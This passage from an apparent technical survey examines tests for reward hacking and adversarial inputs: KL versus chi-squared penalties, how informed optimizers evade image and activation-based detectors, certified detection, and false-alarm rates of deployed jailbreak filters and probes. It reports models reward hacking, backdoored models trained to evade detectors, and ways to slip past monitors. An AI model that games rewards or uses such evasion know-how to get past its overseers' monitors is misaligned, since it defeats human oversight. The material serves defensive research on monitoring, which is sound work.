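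A simple case shows why. Suppose the error under the starting model exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, for every $x \ge 1$. Its average is 1.5, and its standard deviation is 0.87. Now pick a large threshold $t$ and change the model so that a share $10/t$ of its answers have errors above $t$, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold as they were. Errors above $t$ average $1.5t$, so these answers add $\frac{10}{t}\times 1.5t = 15$ to the average, whatever $t$ is. The KL divergence is

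$$\frac{10}{t}\log\frac{10/t}{t^{-3}} + \left(1-\frac{10}{t}\right)\log\frac{1-10/t}{1-t^{-3}} \approx \frac{10}{t}\left(\log(10\,t^2) - 1\right)$$

which goes to zero as $t$ grows, because the logarithm grows much more slowly than $t$. If $V$ is independent of the error, its average does not change.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of answers above it | Average error | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
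|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | 100 thousand |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 16.5 | 0.0024 | 10 million |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 16.5 | 0.00003 | 1 billion |

If the error followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, raising its average by 15 would take 150 nats.

The MOP would also miss this kind of hacking. In the table's middle row, one answer in 10,000 is hacked. Even if the test flags all of them, the share of outliers rises only from 1% to 1.01%, and a tester would need about nine million answers to distinguish this reliably from chance. But each hacked answer is easy to spot from its reward. Under the starting model, an error above 100,000 has a probability of $10^{-15}$, so flagging rewards above a set limit would catch these answers with practically no false alarms. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem altogether, though a bound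 can distort the task when extreme outcomes matter, as in stock trading.

Open reward models don't seem to be heavy-tailed in practice. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from Llama 2 7B Chat with the reward model Starling 7B, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for high-scoring strings of tokens with a faster version of GCG. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability was about −1,340. Producing it in 1% of answers would add 13.4 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.02. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and its experiments needed artificially heavy-tailed rewards to study the effect.

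Yet over-optimization happens with these models too. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to errors that depend on the true quality. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward is exact for very good and very bad answers but has an error with a standard deviation of 2 for average ones. Neither the quality nor the error is heavy-tailed, but almost all extremely high rewards go to average answers with large errors, so selecting harder on the reward eventually yields no gain in quality.

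### A different divergence

The last column of the table uses the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)^2/Q(x) - 1$. It gives far more weight than KL divergence to outcomes that have become much more probable, so it grows as the hacking becomes rarer and more extreme. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue for penalizing this divergence in *Correlated Proxies*. They consider a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the starting policy, and call it reward hacking when optimizing such a proxy makes the true reward worse than it was at the start.

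The bound behind the proposal follows from a short calculation. Rescale the true reward $R$ and the proxy $\tilde R$ so that both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting policy, and let $r > 0$ be their correlation. Then $\tilde R = rR + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$, where $E$ is an error with mean 0 and variance 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can't raise the average of $E$ above $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so its average true reward is at least

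$$\frac1r\left(\text{average proxy reward} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.63 standard deviations. In the heavy-tailed example, the divergence is so large that the bound correctly gives no guarantee that the true reward will rise.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each situation and what it does there. The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions, but an agent that acts differently at a single junction may spend the rest of its time somewhere else. Switching to occupancy measures doesn't fix the heavy-tail problem by itself, since Kwa and colleagues say their result also applies to KL divergence between occupancy measures. The chi-squared divergence blocks their construction, provided the error has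 finite variance. For a chatbot, the switch to occupancy measures matters less because each situation already contains the whole text so far.

Every such penalty depends on a starting policy that is worth staying close to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) objects that Laidlaw and colleagues used reasonably good starting policies in their experiments. With a poor starting policy, a strong penalty keeps the agent performing badly, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy. Outlier tests also depend on the quality of the starting model. If that model performs badly, an answer far from its usual output may be either a hack or a real improvement.

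## Evaluations in which the optimizer knows the test

Most of the detection rates so far describe fixed optimizers. A successful attack can take many forms, and a fixed optimizer produces only the ones its own method favors. Let $\mathcal Q$ be the set of all sample distributions that achieve the optimizer's goal within its budget. Against an informed optimizer, an operator can rely only on the lowest detection rate in this set:

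$$\min_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \Pr_{x\sim Q}(\text{the test flags } x)$$

A fixed optimizer supplies one member of $\mathcal Q$, so the test's detection rate against it may be far above the minimum over $\mathcal Q$. An informed optimizer searches for members that the test misses, but the detection rate against it is still only an upper bound on that minimum, since a better search might find more such members.

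In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested a detector that switches off random parts of a classifier, a technique called dropout, and checks whether the label stays the same. It caught 95% of altered CIFAR-10 photographs from an optimizer that ignored the detector, 60% from their first optimizer that took the detector into account, and 2% from a better one.

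### What a sound evaluation reports

An evaluation should state what the optimizer knows. Carlini and Wagner distinguish an optimizer that is unaware of the detector, one that knows the type of detector and how its owner trained it but doesn't have the trained detector, and one that knows everything about the detector.

An evaluation should also state the optimizer's budget, which for images is usually the largest change allowed. Without a limit, the optimizer could replace a picture of a cat with an ordinary photograph of a dog, which any good detector should accept. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues therefore expect every attack with an unlimited budget to succeed, and they compare such attacks by the size of the change each needed.

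A detection rate means little without a false-positive rate. One detector that Carlini and Wagner examined caught 81% of attacks but also flagged 28% of ordinary images. They recommend reporting the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Finally, the optimized sample has to achieve the attacker's goal. If an image passes the detector but no longer fools the classifier, the defense has worked. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) counts an attack as successful only if the image receives the intended wrong label and passes the detector at a stated false-positive rate.

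Comparing informed and uninformed optimizers helps check the evaluation itself. If knowing the defense barely helps, the informed search has probably failed for technical reasons. Tramèr and colleagues noticed this pattern in a defense that averages a classifier's answers over random mixtures of images. Its developers had reported an accuracy of about 57% under informed attack. In the new evaluation, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% the same classifier achieved with no defense.

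### The record for image detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Six were much weaker than their developers believed, even against an optimizer that did not take the detector into account. Against an optimizer that used full knowledge of the detector, five added no protection, three added a little, and two added more but only on simple data.

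By 2020, developers evaluated nearly all new defenses against an informed optimizer, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But when Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences, not all of them detectors, every one did worse than its developers had reported. Bryniarski and colleagues then re-examined four more detectors.

The table shows results from the three studies. An attack counts as stopped if the detector flags the image or the model does not give it the wrong label. The earlier results for 2017 come from Carlini and Wagner's own tests with an optimizer unaware of the detector, and the other earlier results are the figures first published for each detector.

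| Detector | Data | Re-examined | Stopped, earlier result | Stopped, informed optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained to recognize attacks | MNIST | 2017 | 98.5% | 0% |
| Agreement under dropout | MNIST | 2017 | 75% | 2% |
| Agreement under dropout | CIFAR-10 | 2017 | 95% | 2% |
| Response of the scores to noise | CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 71% | 0% |
| Hidden decoy patterns | CIFAR-10 | 2021 | 98% | 0% |
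| Second network that reads activations | CIFAR-10 | 2021 | at least 87% | 17% |
| Disagreement with a second classifier | CIFAR-10 | 2021 | at least 91% | 7% |
| Differences between neighboring pixels | ImageNet | 2021 | 97% | 1% |

The 2021 results are for a false-positive rate of 5% and changes of at most about 2.5 levels out of 255 per pixel value. At the more usual limit of 8 levels, none of the four detectors stopped any attacks. The ImageNet result is weaker evidence than the rest, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector and replaced its final stage with a small neural network.

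Some apparent successes depended on the dataset. One detector worked on MNIST because the borders of the digit images are almost always black and typical attacks brighten them slightly. The same detector found no difference between original and attacked images on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border. Another detector estimated the density of an image's activations among those of training images with the same label. It offered some protection on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the altered photograph had a higher estimated density than the original 80% of the time.

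The detectors that remained most useful in the 2020 study were trained on altered images. They consist of one network per label. Tramèr and colleagues tested two versions on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false-positive rate, and accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37% for one and from 30% to 11% for the other. A longer search lowered it by only about one more percentage point. Even the better version did worse than an ordinary classifier trained on altered images. This fits Tramèr's reduction, which implies that a detector can't do much better than the best robust classifier.

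### Recent evaluations

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) evaluated five detectors, each against an optimizer aimed at that detector. The paper's own method trains a second classifier, the verifier, on attacks designed to fool it, and flags an image when the verifier gives little support to the first classifier's label. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each detector accepted, at false-positive rates of about 5%. STL-10 is another collection of photographs.

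| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, ignoring correlations | 100% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Classifier's confidence in its label | 99% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Energy, a confidence measure that uses all the scores | 99% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Detector trained on activations | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Verifier | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Verifier, with a limit on the total length of the change | 96% | 95% | 38% |

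The verifier's advantage comes from training on the attacks. When trained without them, it accepted 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.8% in the matching run that included them. But 57% may still be too optimistic, since Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their own detector, and the thirteen evaluations from 2020 show how often developers underestimate informed attacks.

The last row seems to show that protection against a new kind of change carries over to STL-10 but not to the other collections. Differences in how much the optimizer could change the images could also explain this result. For a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image, a change of 8 levels in every pixel value has a length of 1.7, so the length limit of 3.0 allowed larger changes than the verifier had trained for. STL-10 images are larger, and at their original size the same change has a length of 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 may have allowed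 only smaller changes than the verifier had trained for.

The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.006, so a randomly chosen optimized photograph was closer to the mean than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. A two-sided test, which also flags unusually small distances, would have caught many of these photographs, but an optimizer given the lower limit could probably target an ordinary distance instead.

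### What passing the test costs

Even a test that an optimizer can evade is useful if evading it makes the attack weaker or harder to carry out. On MNIST, the changes needed to fool an unprotected classifier had an average length of 2.05. The average rose to 3.81 with the density detector and 3.68 with dropout, and people can begin to notice changes of that size. On CIFAR-10, which is more realistic, dropout made the necessary change about five times as large, but the increase mattered less because the change was still invisible.

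The counting argument suggests that the optimizer will usually sacrifice little of its goal to pass the test when the test's statistics have little to do with that goal. It should sacrifice more when the test measures something the goal requires, as the verifier does by checking the evidence for the label. For language models, *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) found that optimizing against activation monitors defeated monitors that had caught ordinary jailbreaks, but reduced performance on a harder task.

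These experiments don't establish how hard evasion is in general. Most of the image results use small images and measure difficulty by the size of the change, which provides little evidence about an attacker who can submit any image.

### Secret, randomized and numerous tests

Keeping only the trained detector secret gave little protection in a 2017 evaluation by Carlini and Wagner, who gave the optimizer a similar detector trained on different data. Against the classifier retrained to recognize attacks, 98% of the resulting images succeeded, and the average change to an image was only 4% larger than without the defense. Against the density detector on MNIST, an optimizer with 5% of the training data did as well as one with full knowledge.

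Hiding the type of test may help more. *RAID* (2025) evaluated seven detectors of AI-generated images and found that they were generally not robust to optimizers that knew the detector. Images optimized against one detector often fooled others, but mainly ones with a similar architecture. Among detectors built on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, these images succeeded at least 77.6% of the time. An operator might therefore do better with an unusual architecture, at least until an optimizer can learn about it from which samples get through.

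Randomized tests have a mixed record. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and they called randomization the most promising direction. Three years later, Tramèr and colleagues found little benefit in several randomized defenses. One defense discards random pixels and reconstructs the image. When combined with training on altered images, it was 32% accurate under informed attack, while the training alone gives over 40%.

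Repeated attempts can also defeat a randomized test. If a test catches a certain sample 90% of the time and makes a new random choice at each submission, the sample has a 90% chance of passing at least once in 22 submissions. Operators would need to limit repeated submissions or reuse the same random choice for similar samples.

Adding tests can make detection worse, because each test needs a looser limit to keep the overall false-positive rate the same. In an intermediate experiment, the 2020 study's noise detector caught 17% of attacks when it used one type of noise and 10% when it used ten. Both versions measured much the same thing, so combining tests that measure very different properties might still help.

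### Certified detection

Certified detection proves that no successful attack exists within a certain distance, rather than searching for one. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) described a detector that flags every attack within that distance but may also flag ordinary images.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, base their test on the margin $q(x)$, the classifier's highest score minus its second-highest. Suppose that a change of length $\delta$ to the image changes the vector of scores by at most $L\delta$. The number $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. The difference between any two scores then changes by at most $\sqrt2 L\delta$. To give a correctly classified image $x$ a new label, an attack has to erase the old label's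 lead and create a lead for the new one. If $\hat x$ is the altered image, then

$$q(x) + q(\hat x) \le \sqrt2\,L\,\|\hat x - x\|$$

Since $q(x)$ can't be negative, every successful attack within radius $\epsilon$ has a margin of at most $\sqrt2 L\epsilon$. A test that flags all margins up to this limit catches every such attack, even if the optimizer knows everything about the test.

The trade-off is that the test raises false alarms on images that are hard to classify. On CIFAR-10, with a network designed to have a known Lipschitz constant, the test flagged 10.5% of ordinary photographs at a radius of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. Within a radius of 0.1, an attacker can change about 650 of a photograph's 3,072 values by one level. Attackers are usually allowed to change every value by up to 8 levels, which requires a radius of 1.7, where the test would reject almost everything.

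For ordinary networks, the known bounds on $L$ are too loose to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it separately near each image. The guarantee covers only attacks for which the estimate is high enough. At a radius of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the two versions of their detector caught every successful attack and flagged about 30% of ordinary photographs. The guarantee covered about 75% of the attacks. Against an informed optimizer, both versions still caught every attack, but the guarantee covered only about 9%. A more cautious estimate of $L$ raised that coverage to 98% for one version and 78% for the other.

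On ImageNet, at most 2.8% of informed attempts both changed the label and passed the test. The optimizer targeted the margin but not the local estimate, which also affects the test's result, so a fully informed optimizer might succeed more often.

Training the classifier on altered images can reduce the false alarms. At a radius of 0.5, this lowered one version's false-positive rate from 93.6% to 32.2%, and that version still caught over 99% of attacks. Certificates of this kind cover only small changes to a correctly classified image, so they don't apply to a picture that an attacker generates from scratch.

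### Tests used as training penalties

A developer who has a test for reward hacking can subtract the test's score from the reward during training, or hold the test back to check the finished model. If the score is subtracted, the model can increase the combined reward by hacking less or by hacking in a way the test doesn't measure. Training favors whichever loses less of the original reward, and it receives information about the test at every step.

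A test held out of training puts much less optimization pressure on a model than one used in training. If a developer trains ten models and keeps the one with the best test result, the distribution of kept models diverges from the distribution of trained models by at most 1.4 nats. A developer who redesigns the training after every failure applies more pressure, because the redesigns can also favor models that pass without having the property the test is meant to measure.

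Whether to use a penalty depends on how much it reduces hacking and how much it weakens the test. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model that hacks, and a separate test flags 90% of those models and 1% of the others. If the developer repeats training until a model passes, there is a 9% chance that the accepted model hacks. If a penalty weakens the test so that it flags only 10% of hacking models, the accepted model is less likely to hack only if the penalty also reduces the share of hacking runs from 50% to below about 10%.

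Several experiments support the concern that training can weaken a test. In one, Keenan and colleagues trained a backdoored model to keep its Mahalanobis distances low. Bailey and colleagues report that an attacker with full control of training could defeat backdoor detectors, while one who could only add poisoned data partially evaded them. That comparison varies how much of the training the attacker controls, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a penalty.

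The two November 2026 experiments on reward-hacking monitors conflict and don't settle the question either. A more direct experiment would train matching models with and without the penalty, collect new hacks from both, and compare the test's power on each set at the same false-positive rate.

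## Systems in use: false alarms and what operators run

In most experiments so far, optimized samples made up a large share of the test data. They are probably rare in a public AI service, which makes false alarms the main obstacle to using a typicality test. Operators publish little about what they run on real traffic, and none seems to have reported what share of real attacks a typicality test catches.

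### Ten attacks in a million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, ten of them optimized, and its test has a power of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The test raises nine true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If $b$ is the share of requests that are optimized, $p$ the power and $a$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{bp}{bp+(1-b)a}$$

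which is 0.09% here. For half the alarms to be real at the same power, the test can raise only nine false ones, a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million.

If a test flags none of $N$ ordinary requests, the tester can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about $3/N$. Confirming a rate as low as 9 in a million therefore takes about 330,000 ordinary requests without a single alarm. A random sample of that size from the service would contain about three attacks, which someone would have to find and remove.

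A stricter limit also reduces power. If the statistic follows a bell curve and optimization shifts its mean, a two-sided test with a 1% false-positive rate has its limit at 2.6 standard deviations and needs a shift of 3.9 to reach 90% power. For the same shift, raising the limit to 4.4 lowers the false-positive rate to 9 in a million but also lowers power to 28%. Real alarms make up half the total only at a limit of about 4.8, where the test catches about two of the ten attacks.

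### The perplexity tests in NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit for checking what goes into and comes out of a language model. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* documents the toolkit's two perplexity tests, which both compute perplexity with GPT-2 Large. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* explains how to run the toolkit on Red Hat's AI platform. There seem to be no public figures on how many customers turn on the perplexity tests.

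One test divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result exceeds 89.79. It therefore flags long, predictable text, whereas most perplexity filters flag gibberish. A prompt with a perplexity of 20 exceeds the limit at a length of about 1,800, or roughly 300 words if the length is in characters. In NVIDIA's data, the median ratio was 47 for jailbreaks and 2.4 for other prompts, but the highest ratio, 3,419, came from a prompt that was not a jailbreak. The test caught 31% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 7.4%, so an alarm only about quadruples the odds that a prompt is a jailbreak. If ten of a million requests were jailbreaks, the test would catch about three of them and raise about 74,000 false alarms.

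The other test applies to prompts of more than 20 words. It measures the perplexity of a prompt's beginning and end, and flags the prompt if either value exceeds 1,845.65. It caught 49 of 50 prompts made with GCG, at a false-positive rate of 0.04%. However, NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts, so catching 49 of them was practically guaranteed. For new prompts from the same search, the expected detection rate is 49/51, or 96%. In a million requests containing ten such prompts, the test would raise about 400 false alarms, and about one alarm in 40 would be real.

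Nobody seems to have measured these two tests independently. *Breaking the Assumptions*, a 2026 audit, examined a different perplexity filter and found that it flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five limits, although 346 were successful jailbreaks.

NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents the tests as a fast alternative to asking a language model whether each prompt is safe, and one that needs little compute. The tests took an average of 115 milliseconds per prompt on a separate server with a graphics processor, and about two seconds without one. If the server is unreachable, NVIDIA's toolkit lets the request through and logs the failure. The toolkit also offers a classifier trained on examples of jailbreaks.

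### Ordinary requests that look unusual

NVIDIA warns that both tests raise significantly more false alarms on code and non-English text. Its staff also found that the length test wrongly flagged many prompts resembling system instructions, the text developers use to configure a chatbot. Pasted data such as access keys or tables of measurements would probably trigger the other test.

Trained detectors can also raise more false alarms on long prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One probe flagged 1.1% of short, harmless coding prompts but 82% of harmless prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. It scores a prompt by its most suspicious tokens, so long prompts trigger it more often, as they do a windowed perplexity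 filter. If tokens were independent, a two-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per token would be enough to produce the 82% rate. A probe that averages over all tokens flagged only 0.5% of the long harmless prompts, but it missed 99% of attacks placed in long prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues preferred takes weighted averages over short windows and uses the highest. It flagged 0.7% of the short harmless prompts and 1.2% of the long ones, and missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts.

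Role-play also causes false alarms. *SelfGuard* (2026) reports that four research detectors flagged between 7% and 34% of 218 harmless role-play prompts. The best of them flagged 18% of harmless prompts that contained safety-related wording. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examines 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Role-play made up 52% of the use of open-source models there, according to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI. If a detector flagged 7% of that role-play, it would flag at least 3.6% of all use of those models.

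### Drift

The same study shows how much ordinary use can change. Over the study period, Asia's share of use rose from 13% to 31%, and by late 2025 programming prompts averaged more than 20,000 tokens. Suppose a test flags 0.5% of English prompts and 10% of prompts in other languages. If the other languages' share rose from 13% to 31%, the overall false-positive rate would double from 1.7% to 3.4% without any change in the number of attacks.

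Drift increases the false alarm rate by a larger factor when the limit is strict. If ordinary use moves the mean of a normally distributed statistic by half a standard deviation, a two-sided test designed for a false alarm rate of 1% will have a rate of 2%. A test designed for 9 in a million will have a rate of about 41 in a million, more than four times what was intended.

Attacks also change over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from ten months of 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month and didn't update it, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it every week on its own labels reduced the misses to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This worked as well as retraining on human labels because the jailbreaks changed slowly.

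An operator could refit a typicality test to recent traffic, but that traffic would include any attacks the test had missed. Ten attacks in a million requests would hardly affect the reference distribution. But an attacker who sent many unusual, harmless requests could gradually make them look ordinary, then hide an attack among them. Piet and colleagues did not test for this because they assumed that attackers don't try to evade the detector.

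### What large operators run

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for attempts to get help with weapons of mass destruction. A trained linear probe reads the model's activations during every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, a fine-tuned language model. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, in which flags do not affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

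An earlier version refused 0.38% of traffic and increased computation by 23%, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its use. A typicality test with a 1% false-positive rate would therefore be far too disruptive if the operator refused every request it flagged. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini, chose their thresholds by weighting false alarms on unrelated requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

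According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), the company also starts with trained activation probes when it monitors its internal traffic for misbehavior by its own models. The probes are followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. According to *Rogue AI agents*, the probes check every token the model generates.

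Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model cheats on tasks. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, started with simple synthetic code examples and took the difference between the average activations with and without reward hacking. It chose probes partly because having a second language model review everything would be slow and too expensive.

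None of these accounts describes an unsupervised typicality test, meaning one that uses no examples of misconduct. Other operators may run such tests, or these companies may run them without saying so.

The table converts the published rates to flags per million requests. The Anthropic figures include any real attacks that were flagged, while the others count only false alarms.

| Detector | Requests | Flags per million |
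|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, length and perplexity | prompts that are not jailbreaks | 74,400 |
| NVIDIA, perplexity of beginning and end | prompts that are not jailbreaks | 400 |
| Google DeepMind, preferred probe | short coding prompts | 7,000 |
| Google DeepMind, preferred probe | harmless cybersecurity questions | 67,100 |
| Anthropic, probe alone | all traffic | 55,000 |
| Anthropic, whole system | all traffic | 500 |

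Even among Anthropic's 500 flags, at least 98% would be false alarms if only ten requests in a million were attacks. The true share of attacks is unknown.

### Why operators train their probes

A probe is trained to detect a known kind of misconduct, whereas a typicality test flags anything unusual. To build a probe, a developer collects examples with and without the misconduct and finds a direction in the model's activations that separates them. The probe then scores each new request by how far its activations lie along that direction.

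As with diffusion noise, a shift is much easier to detect when its direction is known. If a layer's 4,096 activations are Gaussian and the false-positive rate is 9 in a million, a probe with the correct direction detects a shift of 4.3 standard deviations half the time. For the Mahalanobis distance to detect a shift at the same rate, the shift must be about 20 standard deviations. However, the probe cannot detect a shift of any size at right angles to its direction, so it may miss a new kind of misconduct.

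Probes and typicality tests also raise false alarms on different kinds of requests. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe flagged harmless cybersecurity questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts, because those questions resemble what it is meant to detect. A typicality test is more likely to flag users with rare languages or unusual data, who may have no connection to misconduct.

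Trained probes also work when misconduct is common. Across three open-source models and three benchmarks, Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. If a tester used those attempts as the reference distribution, hacking would count as typical. A typicality test would need a reference from before the hacking began, such as the pre-training answers that Miao and colleagues used.

### Sorting requests and comparing batches

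A typicality test can still help decide which requests to examine more closely. In the example with ten attacks in a million requests, the 1% test reduces the requests to examine from a million to about 10,000. At two minutes each, people would need 333 hours to review them, or 37 hours for every attack found. Suppose instead that a language model reviews the 10,000 requests, recognizes 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests. People then receive about eight real attacks and ten false alarms. This assumes the model stays accurate on the unusual requests that the first test selects, which may be harder to judge.

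This kind of sorting is well documented to save money when trained probes do it. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe that refers only uncertain cases to a language model made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margin of error was wide. A Mahalanobis distance would also take little computation. With 4,096 activations, one distance takes about 34 million operations, or 0.2% of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs to process one token. Most of the expense would come from reviewing the flagged requests.

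Piet and colleagues found that an unsupervised monitor caught some new kinds of attack that a regularly retrained detector had missed. The monitor checks whether a suspicious prompt also makes a model comply with other harmful requests, so it is not a typicality test. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the detector. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to show human analysts possible new threats.

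Comparing batches is useful only if the attacks are concentrated in some of them. If all million requests form one batch, ten attacks raise the expected number of alarms from 10,000 to about 10,009, with a standard deviation of about 100. But suppose all ten attacks come from one account that sends 20 requests, and about 50,000 other accounts also send 20 each. If the operator reviews every account with at least five alarms, it will almost certainly find the attacker. If false alarms are independent, the expected number of innocent accounts it reviews is 0.07.

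Real false alarms cluster by account, because people tend to keep using the same language and asking for the same kind of help. In the worst case, all 10,000 come from 500 accounts whose every request looks unusual, and the operator has 501 accounts to review, including the attacker's. Comparing each account with its own past would remove many of these false alarms, but it requires storing users' histories and doesn't work for new accounts. An attacker can also spread requests over many accounts. Even when the comparison works, the operator learns of the attack only after the fifth alarm, when the model may already have answered several harmful requests.
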